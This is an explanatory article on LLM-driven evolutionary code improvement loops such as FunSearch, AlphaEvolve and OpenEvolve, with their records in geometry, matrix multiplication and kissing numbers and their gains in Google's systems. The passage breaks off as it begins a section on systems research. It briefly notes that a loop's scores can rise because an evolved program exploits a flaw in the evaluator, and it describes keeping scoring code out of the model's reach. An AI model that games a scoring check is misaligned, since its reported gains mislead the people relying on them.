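# Open-ended evolution of software by language models: what AI-driven code improvement loops have and have not achieved

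## How a code improvement loop works

A code improvement loop is a process in which a large language model repeatedly writes programs, called proposals, and an automatic test, called the evaluator, runs and scores them. The scores determine which programs the model sees next. The idea and much of its vocabulary, such as "parents", "mutations" and "populations", come from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that borrows variation and selection from biology. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) calls a system with the same parts an "evolutionary coding agent". Researchers have applied such loops to open problems in mathematics, programming contests and low-level code for graphics processors. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and OpenEvolve is an open-source version of it.

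A code improvement loop can work even when most of the model's proposals are wrong, because each bad proposal uses only one model call and one test before the loop discards it. The loop depends instead on the evaluator, which must be reliable and use little enough compute to run thousands of times. For this reason, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) considers only problems where a program can grade the answer and excludes those that need experiments by hand.

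### Twenty-six circles in a square

Many papers on these loops use the same small geometry problem. The task is to place 26 circles of any size inside a square with sides of length 1 so that no two overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Three numbers describe each circle (two for the centre, one for the radius), so a full answer is a list of 78 numbers.

Checking an answer is easy. Each of the 26 circles must have a radius no larger than the distance from its centre to each of the four sides, which gives 104 conditions. For each of the 325 pairs of circles, the distance between the centres must be at least the sum of the two radii. Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, runs all 429 checks in exact arithmetic on the best packing known, whose radii sum to about 2.635983.

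Finding a good answer is harder. A five-by-five grid of equal circles scores 2.5, and adding a 26th circle in one of the gaps raises that to about 2.541. All higher scores come from irregular layouts, and the best known layout has no symmetry. Agarwal also proved that no layout can score above 2.7169. The best known score is within about 3 percent of that limit, and the exact optimum was still unknown as of August 2026.

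### One round, step by step

A person supplies the starting program. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, this code should already work but perform poorly, and people who have only a description in words should not use the tool. In AlphaEvolve, special comments mark the parts of the code that the model may change, and the rest is a fixed skeleton that calls them. The starting program can be very crude. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, built an open-source loop on top of OpenEvolve and ran it on the 26 circles. Their starting program puts one circle in the middle and the others in two rings, then shrinks the radii until nothing overlaps. It scores 0.9598, well under half of the plain grid's score.

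The next component is the task prompt, the fixed text that tells the model what to do. Wang and colleagues wrote two versions and let the loop draw one at random each time. The first, drawn 30 percent of the time, requests code that places every circle explicitly. The second states that earlier attempts have stalled and requests something fundamentally different. Both include the time limit of 60 seconds, the score to beat, 2.635, and some advice: hexagonal patterns are dense but work poorly at the edges, circles of varied size use space better, and SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has useful optimisation routines. The model therefore receives a fair amount of human knowledge about geometry before it makes its first proposal. Because such advice can change the final result significantly, as Wang and colleagues note, a loop's score partly reflects the work of whoever wrote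 the prompt.

The loop then fills in the rest of the prompt from its archive of earlier programs and their scores. It picks one program as the parent for the model to edit, and usually a few others as examples. In the first round the archive holds only the starting program. In later rounds, the loop may miss better ideas elsewhere if it always picks the best program, but picking at random wastes model calls on weak programs. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) takes the best candidate a fixed 70 percent of the time and explores otherwise. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) shows the model some top scorers and some random picks from the archive.

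The model answers with an edit. Usually this is a patch: an exact stretch of the old code, followed by the code that should replace it. For short programs, or when the whole approach has to change, the loop can ask for a full rewrite instead. Suppose that in this round the model throws out the shrinking rule and writes a call to a numerical solver, which treats all 78 numbers as unknowns and the 429 conditions as constraints. (One of Wang and colleagues' best programs works in just this way, though it took many rounds to arrive.)

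The loop applies the patch to the parent, and the evaluator runs the result. In ThetaEvolve the program writes its layout to a separate file, and the scoring code sits where the model cannot edit it. A valid layout earns the sum of its radii. Failures earn small negative scores, graded by how far the attempt got:

| What went wrong | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer contains no patch | −0.4 |
| The patch changes nothing | −0.3 |
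| The program crashes, runs out of time or returns no layout | −0.2 |
| The layout breaks a rule, for instance by an overlap | −0.1 |

Even for a task this well defined, designing the evaluator involves choices. AlphaEvolve allows no overlap, ShinkaEvolve allows errors up to one ten-millionth, and OpenEvolve allows errors up to one millionth. Strictly speaking, these are slightly different problems. Some of the leading results agree to five decimal places, so comparisons have to account for the different tolerances. Wang and colleagues did so by shrinking their circles slightly.

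When a test takes a lot of time or computing power, designers run it in stages. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved a small program that decides which parts of a language model's working memory to discard when a text grows long. Their evaluator first checks that the code loads, then tries it on a small slice of a benchmark (2 percent in the main run). Only programs that do well there go on to a larger slice. The final score weights the first slice at a quarter and the second at three quarters.

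Last comes selection: the loop decides whether the new program enters the archive and whether an older one must leave. Then the next round begins. In pseudocode, a minimal loop looks like this:

```
archive = { start_program : evaluate(start_program) }

repeat N times:
    parent, examples = choose(archive)
    prompt = task_text + examples + parent + their scores
    edit   = model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
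    score  = evaluate(child)
    if keep(child, score, archive):
        archive[child] = score

return the program in archive with the highest score
```

Novikov and colleagues print a similar loop for AlphaEvolve, with six lines in its body. Systems differ mainly in how they implement `choose` and `keep` and in what they put into the prompt.

Before the loop starts, its designers decide whether the evolved program will state a layout outright or search for one when it runs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, mostly uses search, because one compute-intensive model call then produces a search procedure that can run many times with little compute. Novikov and colleagues suspect that explicit construction suits symmetric answers and that search suits irregular ones. The 26-circle example fits that guess, but it is only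 one case.

### What the archive is for

The simplest archive is a ranked list whose top program is always the next parent. A well-known weakness, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains, is that the search can converge too early on the first good solution and leave other promising regions unexplored. With the circles, a loop might settle on a neat hexagonal layout at 2.55 and spend the rest of its budget making small changes to it. It would then never use as a parent a messier program at 2.40 that could have led to 2.63.

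One remedy is to split the archive into several groups, called islands. A new program joins its parent's island, so each island develops its own line of descent. The loop periodically copies a few of the best programs to neighbouring islands, so that a good idea spreads without taking over at once. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* uses only 25 programs on five islands by default. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine ranking code, lets each program migrate only once so that duplicates do not pile up.

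The other common remedy is MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program of each kind. The designer chooses a few features that describe a program and divides each into bins to form a grid. Each new program is assigned to the cell that matches its features. If the cell already holds a program, the new one replaces it only if it scores higher. Programs compete only within a cell, so a long program built around a solver cannot replace a short one that places circles by hand. RankEvolve combines both remedies by giving each island its own grid. One axis is code length, and the other is the number of characters by which a program's text differs from the rest.

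Those measures only roughly distinguish kinds of program. Two programs can implement the same idea with quite different code, and a grid of this sort will count them as different kinds.

Wang and colleagues replaced this machinery with a plain queue ordered by score and ran the circle task three times with each. The average result fell from 2.35 to 2.05. But the model was very small, and every run finished below 2.541, the score of a plain grid of circles, so the test is weak evidence about strong models near the record. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared MAP-Elites with a rule that only drops the worst program, and found that the loop needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. Both results support keeping some variety, but they don't establish how much a loop needs.

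### From random mutation to model edits

Evolving programs is a much older idea than language models. In genetic programming, which John Koza made widely known in the early 1990s, a computer starts from a population of random programs, scores them, and breeds the better ones by swapping pieces between them or changing pieces at random. The random changes are a problem because even a small change to code tends to break it or turn it into something else, whereas a small change to a neural network's weights usually changes its behaviour only a little. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out that mutating code letter by letter allows an unmanageable number of possible changes, nearly all of them useless. Practitioners therefore treated code as a tree and restricted the changes to sensible blocks, such as a whole if/else statement. This worked, but for every new problem a researcher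 had to decide in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, and that choice limited what it could find.

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced the random change with an edit by a language model. The model had 300 million parameters, tiny by present standards, and was trained on changes that programmers had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a short note on its purpose. To mutate a program, the loop gave the model the code and a made-up note, such as one describing a small change to a particular function, and the model edited the code to match.

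The researchers tested this difference on a function that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd or even. They planted up to five bugs in it, four misnamed variables and one wrong number, and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with each added bug, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model could still fix all five in one edit. The test gives the model an advantage, because the bugs make the code unusual and a model trained on programmers' changes tends strongly to restore ordinary code. But it still isolates the ability that mattered, which is making several changes that only work together.

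In the main experiment, the loop evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots out of masses and springs, a domain in which the model had no training examples. It used a MAP-Elites grid with 12 bins each for robot height, width and mass, giving 1,728 cells. From a handful of simple hand-written designs, it produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. The loop didn't need a special language for evolution because the model could already write Python.

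*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes model edits as a more guided way of moving through the space of programs than conventional mutation. Random mutation is undirected, but it doesn't favor familiar kinds of change. A model proposes the kind of change that programmers tend to make, so the loop may be slow to reach the best program if getting there requires unusual changes.

### Open-endedness and the fixed score

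Lehman and colleagues hoped to go beyond better optimisation and create a process that would keep inventing, as biological evolution and human technology have done. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this ambition. It calls a system open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable.

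The definition works through prediction. The observer watches the artifacts that appear up to time t, builds a statistical model of them, and uses it to predict the artifact at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction. The two conditions are then:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always on its way.
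- **Learnability:** for any artifact T, watching for longer beforehand lowers the expected error. If t < t′ < T, then E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. A screen of random static is learnable because an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, but after that it offers nothing new. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels is novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Novelty and learnability also depend on the observer. An aircraft design may be incomprehensible to a mouse, instructive to an engineering student and already familiar to a superintelligent alien.

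A loop with one fixed score is not open-ended, because it has nothing left to select for once it finds the best answer. In the circle task, the best possible score is somewhere below 2.7169. Optimizing a score directly can also make a loop miss the intermediate steps needed to reach it. Hughes and colleagues cite POET, an earlier system that evolved obstacle courses together with agents to cross them and occasionally moved agents between courses. Some agents eventually crossed courses that direct training could not solve, because skills learned on one course helped them on the next.

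MAP-Elites falls between optimisation and open-ended search. It rewards programs for being different as well as good, but only along axes chosen beforehand, and a grid of 1,728 cells eventually fills up. Lehman and colleagues call a process weakly open-ended if it eventually stops making discoveries and strongly open-ended if it never stops. In 2022 they judged that no algorithm came close to being strongly open-ended. Hughes and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree by specifying a time span. In one of their examples, an agent trained on constantly changing simulated tasks, and its novelty began to level off after about a month. By these standards, most code improvement loops, including some whose papers have "open-ended" in the title, are optimisers that store earlier programs.

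### What a loop can improve

In the circle task, the loop improves a single program, and often only part of it. Poudel and colleagues let the model edit only two functions. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved one function of up to about 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve handles files of several hundred lines.

A loop can also modify a whole codebase. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete Python project containing an optimiser, a neural network that steers it, and the code for training and testing both. A coding agent may change any of it. Each proposal needs a round of training before it can be scored, and the researchers stop after 100 steps. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, generated 512 proposals in every step on the circles, where a test takes about a minute at most.

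The most ambitious target for a loop is the agent that does the improving. An agent is a model together with its scaffold, the code, prompts and tools that let it act. Yu and colleagues' system changes its agents as well as the project. In every round, a "hyper agent" first rewrites the coding agent's instruction files, and may rewrite its own, and then the coding agent works on the project. Such designs descend from the Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, which was to rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs turned out to be impractical, so newer systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine try the change and measure the result. Improvement is harder to measure in an agent than in the circle problem. Yu and colleagues' evaluator scores only the project, so a better way of working shows up only if it soon leads to a better project.

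Researchers agree on most of these components but disagree about what the loop achieves. The archive and its islands add little if a model prompted thousands of times with only the task description would find equally good programs for the same money. A loop may also stop producing new ideas after its early gains, or continue for as long as someone pays to run it. Pelleriti and colleagues ask what a rising score consists of, since new algorithms, retuned constants and ideas already present in the model can all raise it. Scores can also rise because a program exploits a flaw in the scoring or because it overfits, meaning that it improves more on the evaluator than on tests not used for selection. When people must maintain the software, the condition of the code after a model has revised it a hundred times also matters.

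## The case that loops discover new algorithms

Google DeepMind, which built FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, makes the strongest claim for code improvement loops. It holds that a model that is often wrong can, when paired with a reliable evaluator, find things that neither people nor the model alone had found. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which is built on this principle. The paper describes the model's role modestly, as a source of "diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". The evaluator discards the mistakes, and selection accumulates the small gains.

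They also argue that the results must be new. A model that solves a textbook exercise may be recalling the answer from its training data, whereas a record-breaking answer to an open problem has not been published before. This argument holds for the answer, but the method may still be old, since a familiar technique applied for long enough can also set a record.

Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who has worked with AlphaEvolve, values it as a practical aid. In a May 2026 update from Novikov and colleagues, he says mathematicians "can now quickly test potential inequalities for counterexamples", which improves their intuition and makes rigorous proofs easier to find.

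### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch's main test was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 3 (so that 1 + 2 = 0). For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and adding any of the other five lists would break this rule. Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to n = 6. For n = 8, a brute-force search would have to check around 3^1600 possibilities.

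Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a short program that builds a cap set greedily, rather than asking the model for one. The program starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that does not break the rule. The loop could change only the function that assigns the priorities. At first, that function gave all 6,561 lists in eight dimensions the same priority.

In each round, FunSearch draws two priority functions from one island of its archive, favouring high scores and short code. It lists the worse one first, labels them versions 0 and 1, and adds a header for version 2 with no body. Codey, a code-writing model related to Google's PaLM 2, fills in the body, continuing a series that is already improving. The evaluator then uses the new function to build a cap set and counts its members. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each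 with the best program from a surviving island. The published results took on the order of a million model outputs.

In eight dimensions the loop found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached it.

A second result concerns how fast cap sets grow with n. If cₙ is the largest size in dimension n, the growth rate, or capacity, is the supremum of cₙ^(1/n). The set of 512 implies a capacity of at least 512^(1/8), about 2.18, but mathematicians already had a lower bound of 2.2180. The team instead evolved an "admissible set", a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. Their first success raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning code and noticed that it handled its 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They confirmed that the set itself had this symmetry, restricted the search to symmetric sets, and reached 2.2202.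 The best upper bound is 2.756, so a wide gap remains. The episode is good evidence for evolving programs instead of raw answers, because a list of the set's 792 vectors would probably not have revealed the symmetry.

FunSearch also produced algorithms in the usual sense, such as rules for online bin packing. In this problem, a computer receives items one at a time and must immediately put each into a bin of fixed size, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, chooses the bin with the least room that still holds the item. If an item of size 40 arrives and the open bins have 50 and 90 units free, best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 10 that may never be filled. The evolved rules typically use the tightest bin only when the item would nearly fill it, and otherwise choose a roomier one.

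Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a bin-packing rule on small generated examples and tested it on four standard datasets. On the dataset with the fewest items, it cut the share of excess bins from 5.81 percent under best fit to 5.30 percent. On the one with the most items, the share fell from 4.94 to 2.47 percent, although the examples used to evolve the rule included none of that size. Best fit is a simple rule, so beating it is less demanding than setting a mathematical record, but the gain did carry over to held-out tests.

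### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps the basic loop and loosens most of FunSearch's limits. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems roughly as follows:

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function | Whole files, in any language |
| Testing one proposal | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
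| Model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small; larger ones did not help | The strongest available; better ones help |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Also instructions, papers and test results |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

For longer programs, patches are more practical than full rewrites. The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two models. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, generated most of the proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ideas. A model can also write extra instructions for the prompt, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate archive. AlphaEvolve can test programs in stages. Because it needs far fewer proposals than FunSearch, its users can use around 100 hours of computing to test each one.

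Scoring programs on several measures helps even when only one matters. Novikov and colleagues suspect this is because programs that do well on different measures have different structures, so showing the model a mixture leads to more varied proposals.

### Multiplying matrices

The best-known result is about multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications by the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of blocks and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Researchers count multiplications and largely ignore additions because the entries can themselves be large blocks, which take far more work to multiply than to add.

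Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term. AlphaEvolve began with a standard program that searches for such sums by gradient descent, adjusting the numbers in the terms little by little to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each modified program from many random starting points and scored it by the smallest number of terms reached and the share of starts that reached that number. It also rounded the entries in the terms to the nearest whole or half number so that the answer would be exact.

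The model made 15 successive changes to the original search program. It added random noise, a penalty that pulls entries towards whole and half numbers, and a limit on the size of entries that tightens and relaxes in cycles. The resulting program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. According to Novikov and colleagues, nobody had beaten 49 in this setting for 56 years. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

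AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply matrices of 14 different sizes. For example, it cut the number for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix from 93 to 90. It did not improve on 23 multiplications for two 3×3 matrices or 93 for two 5×5 matrices.

Mathematicians soon improved the 48-multiplication method by hand. The original needs complex numbers even if the matrices contain only real ones. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) worked out the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's solution and found a change of coordinates that turns every coefficient into an ordinary fraction. Applied repeatedly to large n×n matrices, their version takes a number of steps proportional to about n^2.7925, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. They also note an earlier announcement of a similar result,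 which makes DeepMind's claim to be first less certain than its paper suggests. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improves the method's accuracy but still uses 48 multiplications.

### Kissing numbers and other records

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in three dimensions. The exact value in 11 dimensions is unknown. The record there stood at 582 for about 40 years, until the mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022. The Finnish research institute HIIT, in *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, also credits him with records in 10 and 14 dimensions. AlphaEvolve then raised the 11-dimensional record to 593.

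That record lasted less than a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents run by different people work on open problems. Each problem has a public evaluator, a leaderboard and a forum. Several agents there refined an arrangement of 594 spheres that still overlapped slightly. One agent replaced the official score with a simpler formula that a standard solver handles well, and the overlaps shrank from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. Most of the inner products between the spheres' positions were then almost whole numbers, so the agent rounded them to get an exact solution.

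Bianchi and colleagues had agents extend the method to 600 spheres. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all contained the same 496 vectors, which suggested a hidden algebraic structure. A search through a wider family of structures then gave an arrangement of 604 spheres. Together AI, where Bianchi works, dates the finished construction to 11 April 2026, and the table of records in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (2024) now lists it. The best known upper bound is 868.

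Like a code improvement loop, EinsteinArena uses an evaluator to score each attempt and a leaderboard that affects what later agents see. But its agents submit coordinates instead of programs, and they discuss failed attempts and ask one another questions. They made the jump to 604 by examining the structure of earlier solutions, which happens less directly in a loop that passes on only programs and scores.

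By May 2026, agents on EinsteinArena had improved on nine of AlphaEvolve's results and on two by TTT-Discover, a system that retrains its model on the problem during the search. Four AlphaEvolve results on the site had not been beaten, including the one for packing 26 circles in a square. The next table shows a selection of results. The autocorrelation problems concern the shape of a function combined with shifted copies of itself, and Erdős's overlap problem is closely related. A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and the aim is to use as few numbers as possible.

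| Problem | Before | AlphaEvolve | Best by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 604, EinsteinArena |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868, another AI system, SimpleTES |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | 1.50286, EinsteinArena |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.961 | 0.9626, EinsteinArena |
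| Difference bases (lower) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | not improved |

Many of these improvements are tiny. In one packing problem, EinsteinArena's agents beat AlphaEvolve's result in the seventh decimal place. AlphaEvolve's result on a problem connected with the prime number theorem was never a record, because people already had much better solutions.

People and loops can improve on each other's results, as happened with the second autocorrelation inequality. AlphaEvolve first raised the bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. After seeing their result, AlphaEvolve's users ran the system for longer. AlphaEvolve also arrived at gradient-based methods, and after several more hours it reached 0.961 with a step function with 50,000 steps.

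### Sixty-seven problems

Individual records are weak evidence of how often the method works. In their first paper, Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases, beat it in about 20 percent, and fell short in roughly 5 percent. Many of the matched answers are probably already optimal, so they could not have been beaten.

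The broadest test is reported in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, for which Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They report that it matched the best known results in most cases, improved on several and fell short on others. Setting up a problem usually took them a few hours at most. On the first autocorrelation inequality, they beat the published bound for a few dollars in model fees by running a cheap model many times. On a harder problem, the cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions.

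In most of these experiments, the goal was to find one good object of a fixed size. In a harder variant, the "generalizer mode", the evolved program must produce a good object for any size, and the evaluator averages its score over many sizes. The clearest success concerns Kakeya sets. In a finite grid of p × p × p points, where p is prime and lines wrap around at the edges, a Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. The first two terms were already known, so the improvement is in the smaller terms after them. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proved the formula, and AlphaProof, a system that writes computer-checkable proofs, formalised the proof. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof,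 so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction of Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, used surfaces so complicated that they were hard to analyse with Deep Think. The mathematicians took this construction as a starting point, simplified the idea themselves, and found a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one previously known.

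Hints from researchers had a large effect on AlphaEvolve's results. For two-dimensional Nikodym sets over certain grids of q × q points, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. When the researchers told it that the better size was possible, without explaining how, it soon found constructions nearly as good and eventually matched the known size. On difference bases, it did not beat the old bound until the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a known construction. AlphaEvolve's record on that problem, one of its few still standing in May 2026, was therefore largely due to a human suggestion.

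AlphaEvolve also always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. The scoring method mattered too. In a problem about how many cylinders can touch one another, a smooth score based on distances guided the search better than a count of touching pairs would have, because a count gives no credit for near misses.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. This is much longer than a setup time of a few hours, probably because a new research question needs many rounds of reformulation, while a practised user can set up a standard problem in an afternoon. In either case, people do much of the work of turning a mathematical question into one that a loop can answer.

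Georgiev and colleagues find that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but that nobody had found because working out the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too much time and effort. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They also concede that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods. They claim its advantage is scale, since a small team can use it to try dozens of problems without a specialist supervising each one.

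### Zarankiewicz numbers

Researchers outside Google can now run such searches cheaply. In its developers' tests, the open-source *CodeEvolve* matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues used OpenEvolve to obtain new mathematical results for $15 to $30 per case (*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, 2026).

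Their problem can be stated using a grid of zeros and ones with 11 rows and 21 columns. The goal is to include as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. The number of ones in any valid grid is a lower bound on the maximum. Other mathematicians had already proved upper bounds, so a grid that reaches the upper bound gives the exact maximum.

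In each test, a proposed program produces two grids. The first must be valid, and the program scores higher if that grid has at least as many ones as the best so far. The second may break the rule, and the program gets a small bonus if this grid breaks it less often than expected for its number of ones. The bonus rewards promising attempts that are not yet valid. Bhan and colleagues ran at least 300 iterations per case, starting with cheaper models and later using a larger share of Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. They also discouraged programs that relied on pure random search.

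They tried 44 open cases and settled three, showing that the maximum is 116 ones for an 11×21 grid, 121 for 11×22 and 132 for 12×22. For the other 41 they give lower bounds, some only one short of the upper bound. As far as they know, nobody had published explicit lower bounds for these cases, so most of the results don't improve on earlier ones. They also tried seven cases with known answers, and the loop reached the right number in only four. If the open cases are similar, a fair number of the 41 bounds could still be raised.

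The three exact values are proved regardless of how the grids were found, but they don't show that a simpler search with the same budget would have failed. Most results in this field raise the same question. Some of the winning programs also contained little of an algorithm. Of the seven programs that reached an exact value, whether new or already known, two did little more than print a finished grid, two built grids from shifted copies of a pattern, and three repeatedly removed some ones and greedily put others back. Bhan and colleagues think the remove-and-repair approach could work for other grid sizes, which would make it a reusable method, whereas a printed grid solves only one case.

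### Problems that suit the method

In all these successes, a program builds an object that a computer can check and score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that the score should show degrees of improvement, and that it helps to isolate the part of the program that needs to evolve. The number of conditions a candidate satisfies is a useful score, while the correctness of a proof is a poor one because a nearly correct proof and a hopeless one both fail.

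The method also tends to prove bounds in only one direction. An arrangement of 604 spheres proves that the kissing number is at least 604, but proving that 605 is impossible requires ruling out every possible arrangement of 605 spheres. Georgiev and colleagues had no way to use AlphaEvolve for strong upper bounds of this kind. Some bounds are exceptions because they come from a calculation that a program can optimise. Loops can also supply part of a larger proof. For example, researchers have used AlphaEvolve to find structures that help show how hard it is to approximate the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of places.

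Many of the "algorithms" that loops discover are mathematical objects. For kissing numbers and autocorrelation inequalities, the evolved program searches for an answer, and mathematicians can mostly ignore the program once they have it. The bin-packing rules and the 48-multiplication method are algorithms that other people can run on new inputs. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres is also an algorithm, but its value lies in the computing it saves.

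AI systems have also produced important mathematics by other methods. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Pro models with resolving many of the problems Paul Erdős posed. It also credits Astra, then an internal OpenAI model, with ten results on longstanding problems. These include the existence of non-sofic groups, which are infinite groups that finite permutations cannot approximate, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a statement about operator algebras. The paper attributes these results to the models and not to an evolutionary search over programs. Likewise, there is no reason to credit the large AI proofs of late 2026 to a code improvement loop without a published account of a scored population of programs.

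Other AI methods now compete with evolutionary search, even on kissing numbers. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Qiushi Engine, a team of AI agents that conducts research autonomously, to set new lower bounds in 19 of the dimensions between 25 and 55. They argue that such systems can find new mathematical representations as well as optimise within a fixed formulation. AlphaEvolve's users mostly did the work of finding representations themselves.

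## The case that loops speed up software in use

A faster program is useful even if it contains no new idea. Some researchers and companies therefore see the best use of code improvement loops as performance engineering, which means making software run faster or use fewer resources. The evaluator can time a program before and after an edit and test whether it still gives the right answers. A gain in software in use is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because real users and workloads produce situations that the benchmark's designers did not choose.

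### Google's own systems

The best evidence comes from Google. Since spring 2024 or earlier, Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, has used a scheduling rule written by AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, so the same machines can complete more tasks. The rule is readable code, which makes it easier to predict and debug.

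AlphaEvolve has also improved several kernels, which are small routines that each carry out one demanding calculation. It found a better way to divide up the work in a kernel that multiplies large matrices during the training of Google's Gemini language models. It also improved FlashAttention, a fast implementation of the attention calculation in transformer models. The table also includes a later result for Spanner, Google's distributed database, where "write amplification" means the amount of data written to storage relative to the amount in the original request.

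| Code | Baseline | Reported gain | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg scheduling rule | Google's existing scheduling | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Over a year by May 2025 |
| Gemini training kernel | The existing kernel | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | Not given |
| FlashAttention on GPUs | Existing code of a kind that compilers already optimise heavily | Up to 32.5% faster | Not given |
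| Spanner storage maintenance | The existing rules | Write amplification down 20% | Not given |

Google measured all of these gains itself, on systems that outsiders cannot inspect. In their May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a core component of Google's infrastructure but give no new figure for Borg. Only the scheduling rule has public evidence of a gain that lasted more than a year.

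### Algorithms from systems research

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at UC Berkeley tested whether loops could also beat published algorithms. They applied loops, mainly OpenEvolve, to 11 problems from research on networks, databases and other computer systems, and they describe four areas in detail.

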